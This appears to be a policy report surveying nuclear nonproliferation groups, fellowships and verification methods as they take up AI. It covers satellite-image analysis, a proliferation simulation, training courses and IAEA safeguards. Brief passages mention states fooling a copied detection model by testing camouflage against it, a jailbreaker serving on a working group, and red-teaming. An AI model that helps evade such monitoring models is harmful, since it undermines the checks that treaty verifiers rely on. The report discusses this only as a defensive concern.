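Berghofer told Carnegie about the same gap between nuclear and AI expertise that Williams sees at NTI. A large think tank can hire people from both fields. The Association has Liang, who began there as an intern in 2011 and earned a doctorate on how governments manage their arms industries. He also kept his other duties, and in early 2026 he was reporting in the Association's journal on a defense bill that requires at least 400 land-based missiles to stay in service.

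In the same interview, Liang said that some AI failures have technical solutions while others need more human oversight, and that the responsible authorities must be able to understand and audit any solution. The work divides roughly this way. Suppose the menu included a rule against using a warning model in conditions unlike those it was trained on. An AI specialist would have to find a way to detect such conditions, and an expert in nuclear operations would have to judge whether an officer could act on the result in a few minutes. The Association's job would then be to explain the rule to legislators and diplomats who know neither field.

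The Arms Control Association has also brought in expertise through its journal, which costs much less than hiring. In September 2025 it published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, in which Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for great caution. He wrote that no model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that wargames and tabletop exercises are crucial but not sufficient. That limits what the second step in Firebreaks can show. An exercise may reveal that officers ignore or misunderstand a safeguard, but a safeguard that works in an exercise might still fail in a crisis.

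Some specialists doubt that the problem is as urgent as the project assumes. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton, who won a grant in the same round, told Carnegie there was little evidence that the past decade's inventions had significantly changed any country's nuclear strategy. They blamed over-promising and corporate and military interests for much of the excitement. Their argument is mainly about strategy, but a country can put AI into its warning and planning systems without changing its strategy. If they are right about the hype, Firebreaks has more time than its founders think, but it risks writing rules for systems that nobody builds.

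### Congress, the Church and the Pentagon

The Arms Control Association's contacts in Congress are among its main assets, and it has used them more on nuclear matters than on AI. Its August newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), covers both. When the Trump administration completed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July, the Association sent a detailed memo to every congressional office within 24 hours. On AI, the newsletter advertises the September briefing and asks readers for a "special financial gift" to strengthen the Association's work, but mentions no AI bill or testimony.

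The difference arose because Congress had 90 session days to block or amend the Saudi agreement after receiving it, so a legislator could take a specific action based on the memo. Kimball called in July for new national legislation on AI but did not name a bill, and Firebreaks has not yet provided the text for one.

Other contacts have carried over better. According to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, the speakers at the September briefing were Shanahan, Herbert Lin of Stanford, Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations and Matthew Sharp, a former State Department official for nuclear affairs. Sharp had also spoken on nuclear diplomacy at the annual meeting in June.

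The Association also has ties to the Catholic Church. John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe and a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, was a keynote speaker at the June meeting. Six weeks later, Kimball gave his speech at the Vatican gathering of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, in which two members of the Association's board also took part. The participants included senior people from AI companies, whom the Association would have had trouble bringing together by itself.

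### Groups that added AI to existing work

It is harder to tell how much the Stimson Center, the think tank that Michael Krepon co-founded, works on AI. It shared in MacArthur's closing grants as an established nuclear organization, but it was neither a winner nor a named partner in the Carnegie round that paid for Firebreaks. Its absence from that round is weak evidence, since a think tank can work on AI in an office unrelated to nuclear weapons and with money from funders outside the nuclear field.

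The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which John Tierney directs, publishes on AI only occasionally. The first page of its *Artificial Intelligence* archive lists three items from fall 2023, then nothing until May 2026. The 2023 items are a fact sheet on quantum computing, cloud computing and similar tools, a podcast on open-source intelligence, and an article on cyberattacks. AI is not on the website's list of policy issues.

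The newest item is *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 16, 2026) by Rana Agahi, an intern at the center that fall. Agahi writes that today's early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. An intern's article can be sound, but it takes few of the organization's resources and may not be followed up once the internship ends.

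The May article is the clearest case of one of these groups taking a position on an AI bill. It argued that the law should set the limits on military AI, rather than leaving them to the Pentagon and Silicon Valley alone. It urged Congress to build on a proposal by Elissa Slotkin, whose bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons was already public. There is no sign that the center helped write the proposal.

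At the Council on Strategic Risks, where Yong-Bee Lim worked before he joined the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Vice President Mallory Stewart now works on AI as part of her existing job. She was previously assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden. In July 2025 she attended a Chicago meeting where nuclear experts briefed Nobel laureates, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports her views on AI.

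Stewart wants as much risk reduction as possible, with constant reassessment, but thinks that cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem. She doubts that governments can regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon's basic capacity stays the same while an AI system's keeps changing. Stewart, who spent years in government, also said that warnings about AI have to appeal to officials who see it as a source of power for themselves.

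## Open-source analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and similar groups

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) is part of Middlebury College in Vermont but is based in Monterey, California. Its analysts found the Chinese missile silos near Yumen. William Potter founded the center in 1989. Potter (2026), in *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter*, calls it the world's largest nongovernmental organization working against the spread and use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, who directs its East Asia program, leads a team that tracks nuclear developments through open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as satellite images, trade records and social media.

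### From a satellite image to a count of silos

The Chinese silos are a good example of how this work is done. Commercial satellites now photograph the ground daily, so an analyst who notices fresh digging in a desert can go back through older images and see when it started. One round excavation might be a well or a mine, and more than a hundred similar, evenly spaced ones might be a wind farm, but the domes over the Chinese sites ruled out turbines.

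Overhead images can't show which missile a silo is for, so analysts look for that in Chinese material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking the DF Express* lists writings, footage and interviews from official media and private citizens among analysts' main sources. The notes to *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (2023), a podcast from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, mention a Chinese television show about the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. Because the producers of such a show choose what viewers see, it is better evidence for details they didn't think about, such as the hills behind a launcher, than for a unit's readiness.

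Estimating a total from what is visible takes a model. The Federation's analysts used a very simple one at Hami, where they saw 33 sites and estimated about 110 silos by assuming that the grid would continue. They had inferred roughly 70 percent of the total, and the estimate would have been wrong if China had stopped building early.

Finally, analysts check their conclusion against a source with different evidence. The Hami find supported the interpretation of the Yumen site, but the two teams use the same methods and could make the same mistakes. Governments have their own satellites, and the Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military confirmed that the holes were silos, counting at least 300 new ones in three fields.

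The PIR Center's *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) in International Security and Nonproliferation Research* (2025), written for a course in Moscow, cites estimates of the size of North Korean missiles based on parade photographs. For example, if a truck wheel known to be 1.2 meters across is 30 pixels wide in a photograph and the missile above it is 500 pixels long, the missile is about 20 meters long. Its length and width limit how much fuel it can carry, and so how far it can fly.

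### Where machine learning comes in

Analysts spend most of their time searching, and they first used machine learning to help with this. Programs look for particular objects in images, sort large amounts of text, and pick unusual companies out of trade data. Ian Stewart, who ran the CNS office in Washington, wrote in *A Research and Training Agenda on Artificial Intelligence for WMD Nonproliferation* (2024) that he had worked on such methods for at least a decade, and that the current enthusiasm left him "both excited and hesitant". CNS was therefore using AI as a tool before ChatGPT arrived.

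Published results tend to describe what a program found rather than how often it was wrong. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a pilot in which machine learning produced 50 new leads from more than four million trade records. A lead is only a company worth a closer look, and the total doesn't measure how many smugglers the program missed. C4ADS (2021), the research group that handled the data, listed uneven records and regional differences in trade among the limits. Kramer, in *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, quotes an outside expert who doubted that the benefits outweighed the costs.

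Error rates matter a great deal here because the targets are rare. Suppose a program searches a million image tiles, of which 100 contain a silo. If it finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other tiles, the analyst receives about 10,000 false alarms along with the 95 silos, even though the program classified 99 percent of the tiles correctly. To make half the alerts real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. The analyst can still rule out many of the false alarms, because they will probably be scattered, while silos come in groups.

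A country that wants to hide something will also try to fool the models that monitors use. If it obtained a copy of a model, it could keep testing its camouflage until the model no longer detected it. CNS staff have recognized this danger. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) therefore want these models to be protected.

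### What CNS staff have written about AI

In a November 2023 survey of its work, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) named about ten people working on some aspect of AI. Nearly all were nonproliferation researchers who had added AI to an existing subject. Allison Berke, who directs the chemical and biological program, was studying whether AI design tools could produce new toxins. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, the scientist in residence, was testing whether simulated negotiators and inspectors could help with arms control. Staff were also in talks with technology companies about "red-teaming", or trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses.

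Their best-known contribution that year was an argument against regulating advanced AI through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as OpenAI had suggested. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a danger is and that it is credible. Everyone understood how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could. Ankit Panda raised a different objection, that inspectors would have no measurable quantity to count. A frightening enough accident might overcome Stewart's objection without resolving Panda's.

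CNS's 2023 survey also credits Dalnoki-Veress, Robert Shaw and Miles Pomper with a report on 3D-printed weapon parts that warned about generative AI. The three had earlier contributed to *WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing* (Daase et al., 2019), which argued that too much of the research on 3D printing had been about nuclear weapons alone. 3D printing and AI are more worrying together. Export controls work largely by watching for shipments of specialized parts, and a government that can print a part doesn't need to import it. It still needs a good design file and someone who knows how to correct a failed print, and AI might help with both.

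Natasha Bajema has written the Center's main guides for officials. Carnegie Corporation of New York funded *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a primer for diplomats. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025). Rebecca Hersman, a former director of that agency who now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, later spoke on the opening panel of the Center's AI conference, according to its program, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Some of the Center's government contacts have therefore carried over to AI, partly because the officials moved into that field too.

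The conference took place in April 2026 at Asilomar, near Monterey, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), more than 100 people came from AI companies, national laboratories, foreign ministries and elsewhere, and a Middlebury graduate, George C. Lee II, paid for it. Seven principles followed in June. The conference secretariat adopted them, and the listed authors are Potter and four colleagues, so the principles don't commit any of the companies or ministries that attended. Almost everyone accepts some of them, such as human control over nuclear use. The one on developers goes further, calling AI companies "geopolitical actors" and asking them to assess a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it.

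### A simulation of hiders and seekers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), David Allison and Stephen Herzog examined whether new technology will help states hide a bomb program more than it helps others find one. Allison is at Yale, and Herzog joined CNS after starting the research in Zurich. The Society for Risk Analysis named their article the best paper of 2025.

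They assign two scores. P covers the tools that help a state build a bomb secretly, such as 3D printers, simulation software and AI. D covers the tools that detect such an effort, such as satellites, sensors and trade analysis. The key measure is P minus D. In 2025 they set P at 20 and D at 50, a 30-point lead for detection.

P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120:

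P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years and g is the speed of growth. D rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. The ordinary path has two jumps, of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" path, governments make three larger improvements, of 12, 10 and 10 points, in years 1, 3 and 6.

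The gap sets the chance that monitors catch a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection never falls below 10 percent, since a defector or a lucky photograph could always expose a program. The curve is steep near zero, so monitors catch 89 percent of programs when they lead by 5 points but only 21 percent when they trail by 5. The moonshot makes the curve steeper by raising its steepness parameter from 0.4 to 0.6.

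Finally, they assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret program, or one attempt among them every 20 years on average. In one version of the model, the rate can quadruple once P is far ahead, because more governments think they could get away with it.

The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The overtaking times follow from the formula for P and the dates of the upgrades.

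| AI progress (early doubling time of P) | Detection upgrades | Years until P overtakes D | Chance, steady rate of attempts | Chance, rate rises with P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | Ordinary | 6.3 | 16% | 16% |
| Limited (36 months) | Moonshot | 10.3 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | Ordinary | 4.4 | 23% | 30% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | Moonshot | 7.2 | 12% | 12% |
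| Transformative (7 months) | Ordinary | 1.1 | 33% | 76% |
| Transformative (7 months) | Moonshot | 1.4 | 32% | 59% |

Better detection helps a great deal if AI improves slowly and very little if it improves fast. In the fastest case, hiders overtake seekers about four months later with the moonshot than without it. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments in that case would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

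Much of this result comes from the assumptions. P can climb to 120, while even the moonshot stops at 82, so hiders eventually win in every scenario and only the date varies. The row with the lowest risk, under 1 percent, depends on ending the count at ten years. Allison and Herzog describe the detectors in that row as staying ahead indefinitely, but by their formula hiders overtake them about four months after the decade ends.

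The model also doesn't support their policy statement that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk when AI improves fastest. The formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent.

They say openly that the model is meant to organize the argument rather than to predict, and they have put an interactive version online so that skeptics can change the numbers. Some also dispute the premise that AI helps hiders so much. Montgomery, whose work the modelers discuss, argues that states struggle to absorb new technology into a nuclear program, and Austin Long likewise expects AI to have little effect on the spread of the bomb. The modelers reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so a state will have people who know how to use it, just as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force. But fissile material, unlike drones,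 is expensive. Even with good advice from AI on running centrifuges, a state would still have to build a plant, feed it uranium and keep it hidden.

### The Center after the Monterey closures

Until recently CNS worked alongside a graduate school, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all the institute's in-person programs and two of its online ones. In April 2026 the college decided to close the remaining online master's programs, and all programs will end by summer 2027. Soka University of America has agreed to buy the Monterey campus and plans to continue some graduate programs there, according to Middlebury. CNS stays with Middlebury and keeps its offices in Monterey, Washington and Vienna.

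The Center has also gained an office on the college's main campus in Vermont, which Herzog runs and where he teaches undergraduates. The office brings the Center closer to the people who decide its future, but it doesn't replace the graduate school, whose master's students could work as research assistants at the Institute's centers and give more time to a subject than an undergraduate taking one course in it. Monterey's closeness to Silicon Valley is still an advantage for AI work, and Potter says the Center works closely with major AI companies there.

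The Center's dependence on outside money may have helped it survive, since a college that needs to save money has less reason to cut a unit that raises its own funds. But it also means that the AI work can expand or shrink with each grant, as CNS warned in its 2023 survey. The known sponsors of that work since then are a foundation, a defense agency and an alumnus, and none of them mainly funds AI safety.

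### Three similar groups

The podcast on open-source intelligence had guests from CNS, Open Nuclear Network and the Federation's Nuclear Information Project. The same few organizations appear repeatedly in this field.

Open Nuclear Network is a program of PAX sapiens Austria. PAX sapiens also belongs to the consortium that funds nuclear work, so the network is unusually close to a funder. The network's analysis has concentrated on the Korean peninsula. For AI it has turned to an outside author, Alice Saltini of CNS. In *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0*, Saltini (2025) argued that worrying only about future superhuman systems distracts from the AI that armies are already adopting for conventional war, which may affect nuclear decisions because conventional and nuclear command systems overlap.

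VERTIC, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre in London, specializes in how to check that countries comply with treaties. In January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York listed $300,000 for it to estimate China's stocks of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, with "advanced open-source intelligence". To estimate plutonium, an analyst can start with how long a reactor ran, which steam or heat in satellite images may reveal. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of the right type makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. A 250-megawatt reactor that ran for 300 days would have made about 70 kilograms. Software could help search years of images for days with steam.

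The Nuclear Information Project, which works with the methods used to find the silos, had only a supporting role in the Federation's AI work. All three groups have mostly kept to nuclear subjects. Saltini's article and the Federation's February roundtable were mainly about AI in nuclear forces.

### Turning the same skills on AI

In satellite images, a large AI data center has much in common with a nuclear plant. Both are big, connect to heavy power lines and have to shed heat. An analyst who has learned to judge a reactor's activity from its cooling towers could learn to estimate a data center's power use from its cooling equipment.

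Epoch AI, a research group that began by studying trends in machine learning and had no nuclear background, already estimates computing capacity from satellite images and public records such as building permits. Estimating capacity from power use requires knowledge of the chips, and an AI researcher may learn to read satellite images more easily than a missile analyst could learn about chips.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) has approached AI differently, by studying what foreign states do with it, which is familiar work for people who follow weapons programs. Stewart led projects on Chinese and Russian military uses of machine learning, partly to see what export controls could do about them. Hyuk Kim, a research fellow, studied how North Korea and China were applying machine learning to wargames and nuclear reactors. The recent AI work that CNS lists on its website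 covers the monitoring of nuclear and missile programs, the protection of nuclear sites and the governance of AI, but not data centers or chips.

Tracing chip sales would better suit analysts who track nuclear smuggling. In both cases, buyers under sanctions use front companies and route goods through third countries, and shipping records may show a firm with no history in electronics suddenly importing large quantities. Chips are harder to trace in one respect, because thousands of honest businesses buy them, while few customers have an innocent use for centrifuge parts.

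Among the Center's analysts, Lewis has moved furthest toward AI itself, through his place on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

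## Fellowships and courses that teach AI to nuclear specialists

Most nuclear specialists can't learn about AI inside an AI company, as Jeffrey Lewis can, or leave their jobs for a second degree. The Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator is a course for them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in Oakland, California, runs it on a $400,000 grant that Carnegie Corporation of New York approved in December 2025.

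### What the Accelerator teaches

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026), participants start with five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they watch demonstrations, meet AI developers and see how they test their models. They then attend a monthly online seminar and work in small groups, called policy labs, on tools or frameworks that officials could use. The exercises deal with early warning, escalation, verification and crisis communication. The first round runs from March to December 2026, and participants keep their jobs.

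This makes the course cheap, at roughly $6,700 to $8,000 per person. The grant lasts 24 months and should cover 25 to 30 people a year. In 2024, a long-running nuclear policy course in San Diego charged professionals $7,500 for ten days with housing, according to IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats*.

Applicants typically need at least seven to ten years' experience. The Institute judges them on how close they are to decision-making, their record in nuclear policy, their readiness to engage with AI, whether they can use what they learn, and what they would add to a mixed group. For the first round it preferred people from the United States, its allies and its partners, and it hopes to widen the intake next time. Until it does, the course can't also bring together Americans, Russians and Chinese, who would have to agree on any limits.

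### Who got in

The Accelerator's funder and organizer have described it differently. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, the gap in technical knowledge is among nuclear experts "in civil society and academia", and fellows will develop research projects with mentors. But the Institute told applicants that it wanted people with near-term influence on policy and that the Accelerator is not a research fellowship.

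The Institute for Security and Technology's version won, and the Institute chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants. The table sorts them by the employers listed in its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026).

| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| War Department and armed forces, including the Naval Academy | 8 |
| Energy Department, its laboratories and a weapons plant | 7 |
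| State Department | 2 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 1 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center | 2 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 2 |
| Universities | 1 |
| Grant-makers | 1 |

Eighteen of the 26 work for the US government or at sites that contractors run for it. Only three come from the groups Carnegie was worried about: Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Patricia Jaworek of NTI, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine. The Federation of American Scientists, the Arms Control Association, Stimson and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies have nobody on the list, though perhaps none of their staff applied.

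There is a good case for choosing officials. Four of the participants work for the Joint Staff, which advises the president on military matters, and one of them may have to comment next month on an AI purchase that a think tank analyst may never hear about. But officials rarely criticize their own department's purchases in public, and the outsiders who could do so have the least access to this kind of training.

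Some participants already have experience with AI. Jaworek co-wrote NTI's FutureSafe report on AI and nuclear security. The Institute says others lead talks at the UN on military AI, study the use of AI in satellite monitoring of nuclear weapons, or work on the ethics of AI in nuclear safeguards. These participants will probably gain more from the contacts than from the lessons.

### What about fifty hours can teach

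Five eight-hour days and nine 90-minute seminars would total about 54 hours, plus time in the policy labs. That is enough to learn what to ask an AI vendor.

Suppose a contractor reports that a program for sorting warning data made no serious mistake in 300 test runs. If the program's true failure rate is p, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

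If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n test runs falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. So 300 clean runs rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 percent. To rule out anything worse than one failure in 10,000, the contractor would need about 30,000 clean runs. The runs also have to resemble real use, and nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

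A nuclear officer can learn this in a morning without writing any code, and can then ask how many runs there were and who created the test data. The officer could also ask whether two programs meant to check each other were trained on the same data, because they might then make the same mistake.

Designing those 30,000 runs is much harder and takes someone who knows where such models tend to fail, usually from years of building or attacking them. A course of this length also wouldn't prepare anyone to audit a model or detect tampering with its training data. The organizers don't supply that expertise themselves, so the technical teaching depends on which outsiders agree to come. Sahil Shah, who heads the Accelerator, has worked at the European Leadership Network and the Council on Strategic Risks and advises the Swiss delegation on the Nonproliferation Treaty, according to the Institute for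 Security and Technology's *Sahil V. Shah* page.

Impressions of particular tools also go out of date quickly. Someone who sees a model fail at a task in the spring may still tell colleagues in December that AI can't do it, after developers have released a better model. The questions about testing will stay useful for longer.

Secrecy is another limit. Much of what the officers know about warning and command is classified, and the participants are nationals of six countries, so the labs presumably use public or invented cases. The AI specialists will learn something about how nuclear decisions work, but not the details they would need to judge a real system.

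### The AI and NC3 initiative

The Institute's other project on the subject has nuclear and AI specialists work on the same problem for a year or more, which may teach both groups more than a course would. It grew out of several years' work. In June 2021 Carnegie funded a 14-month study of how new technology affects nuclear stability, including trends in command and control. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) covered the risks of AI in NC3 and measures that might build confidence between rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* describes a workshop the Institute held in Washington in April 2025 for sixty officials, technical experts and others.

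Longview Philanthropy is paying for the current phase, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The membership list, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), has 66 names in four working groups, not counting the chairs:

- competition in AI between states (12)
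- views from other countries (20)
- the technical development of AI (18)
- norms and governance (16)

An eight-member executive committee is meant to test the recommendations before they reach the Pentagon, Strategic Command, the National Security Council and AI companies. One member, Rebecca Hersman, also chairs the group on other countries' views. She ran the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, when it held its *PONI 2019 Summer Conference* (2019). She later led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before joining GovAI. The other members include Austin Long, Jack Shanahan and Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command.

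The AI specialists are a more unusual mix. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Geoff Schaefer works on AI strategy for Leidos, a defense contractor that might one day sell the kind of system under discussion. Ramsay Brown, who chairs the technical group, is a computational neuroscientist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. One member of his group appears only as "Pliny the Elder", presumably the hacker known by a version of that name for jailbreaking language models. That person probably knows more about how a model can go wrong than anyone on the nuclear side.

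Many of the nuclear members have already worked on AI elsewhere. They include Jon Wolfsthal, who started the Federation of American Scientists' AI project, Natasha Bajema of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, Wilfred Wan and Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI, and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. This may explain any similarity between the recommendations and those of other groups.

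Funders are taking part too. Matthew Gentzel and Max Hoell of Longview are in two of the working groups, and James McKeon, a program officer at Carnegie, is in the same group as Gentzel. Hoell also participates in the Accelerator. Longview's staff are therefore helping to develop recommendations that Longview is paying for. They may well have useful knowledge, but other members may hope for grants from Longview and be slower to disagree with them.

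The initiative had held half of its planned meetings by June 2026, including one in Washington with 83 participants. Its final recommendations are due late in the year. Its premise is that states are already putting AI into NC3 and need guidance on doing so responsibly. Daryl Kimball, by contrast, starts with a list of uses he wants to rule out.

### How much AI has entered the older programs

The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) has run the Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp, a course in San Diego, since 2003. Its agendas are evidence of how an established program has added AI to its curriculum. The summer 2022 agenda, IGCC's *Public Policy & Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2023), has a lecture on cyber risks but none with AI in its title. The 2024 agenda, IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2024), has a 90-minute lecture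 called "AI and Strategic Stability" by Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

Reddie gave the lecture again in 2025 and 2026. In each of the three years, it was one of 34 scheduled lectures. AI must also come up in others, such as those on command and control or intelligence, so the course spends at least 90 minutes on it. But the publicity makes AI look like a larger part of the course. *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Enters Its Third Decade*, Ryan's article for the institute about the 2024 course, puts AI first among the subjects that intersect with nuclear weapons.

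The National Nuclear Security Administration had awarded money for the 2026 boot camp, but the award was frozen and Longview stepped in with funding, according to IGCC (2026). The agenda still had a single lecture on AI, despite Longview's interest in the subject. Longview may not have asked for more, or its money may have come too late to change the program.

The boot camp accepted 32 of nearly 150 applicants in 2026. About half of those accepted had technical training, and 13 were from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Gibbons lectured there on proliferation in July, partway through her year in the Accelerator. If lecturers like her start using what they learn, they could bring more AI into the boot camp without adding sessions on it.

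There is less evidence from the CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues, where younger specialists present their research. One panel in CSIS's *Capstone Conference Agenda* (2023) had talks on traditional subjects, including Japanese nuclear ambitions, how allies see American modernization, and the submarine pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. A single panel can't show how much the project covered AI that year. The introduction to a project volume that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted in December 2025 listed AI with hypersonic weapons, autonomous systems and cyber capabilities as technologies that shorten decision times.

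The Stanton Foundation funds nuclear security fellowships at universities and think tanks, which involve AI only if a fellow chooses to study it. David Allison was a Stanton postdoctoral fellow in 2023, two years before he and Stephen Herzog published their simulation of secret bomb programs. Ankit Panda also holds a Stanton fellowship, at the Carnegie Endowment. Two examples are too few to show how common it is for fellows to work on AI.

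The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship places recent graduates with Washington organizations for six to nine months, so its fellows work on AI only if they choose a host that does. The stated purpose of the fellowship's latest grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York, $320,000 over two years, doesn't mention AI. Carnegie approved that grant on the same day as the larger one for the Accelerator (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025).

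### Sending technologists instead

The Horizon Fellowship, which placed two fellows at the Federation of American Scientists, instead teaches policy to people who already understand AI or biotechnology. They learn by doing policy work full-time. A year of that is about 2,000 hours, nearly forty times the teaching time in the Accelerator.

Other programs attract similar people. One of IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, Severin Field, wrote a computer science thesis on locating abilities inside language models and worked as an engineer at Intel. Another, Fabio Garcia, is a Marine Corps pilot who used an earlier fellowship to build AI agents that speed up military paperwork. His case suggests that a military officer can learn to build these tools if given far more than five days.

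Placing technologists in nuclear offices costs much more per person than training nuclear specialists. If a placement costs $100,000 a year, the Accelerator's whole grant would pay for two technologists for two years instead of training 50 to 60 specialists. A technologist would arrive knowing little about nuclear operations and might wait months for a security clearance. Offices that have to test AI systems still need a technologist, but the course makes more sense for offices that only have to recognize when to call one.

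### Where the alumni went

The boot camp has more than 550 alumni. IGCC doesn't break them down by employer, but it names six, including Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, and Heather Williams, who now runs the CSIS project. None of the six is known mainly for work on AI. For the other older programs, the evidence is individual careers such as Hersman's and Allison's, which can't show what share of alumni took up AI.

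The Accelerator has no results yet, and its first participants finish in December 2026. A later list of their employers wouldn't show much, since the course is meant to change what they do in the jobs they already have. A testing requirement or purchase that one of them changed would be better evidence, but much of that will probably stay secret in the military and the weapons laboratories.

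## Nuclear verification specialists in the work on verifying AI agreements

If governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on a similar problem for decades. The agency reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Researchers who work on AI agreements have studied its methods closely, but few, if any, seem to have worked at the agency or in a nuclear weapons laboratory.

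### How safeguards work

In nuclear verification, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because false details are easier to disprove than vague claims. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of Syria, which said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The IAEA, which concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor, noted that the shipping papers listed the barite's purpose as acid filtration.

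Inspectors then compare each site's records with what they find there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 880, it should have 420 left. If inspectors measure 417, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, which could mean theft or imprecise scales. Imprecision is a bigger problem in a bigger plant. One that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms even if none was stolen.

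Seals and cameras fill part of this gap. Inspectors put a tamper-evident seal on a container or point a camera at a storeroom. If the seal or footage shows no disturbance, they can rely on their last count. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

During inspections, inspectors count items, check serial numbers, weigh cans, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Some states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement based on a 1997 model. It lets inspectors ask to visit nearly any location and wipe surfaces to check for particles of nuclear material.

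The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it should detect the loss. It uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that making bomb parts would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. In July 2025 it reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA 2025).

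Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, want these figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth, according to a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The new figures would be roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

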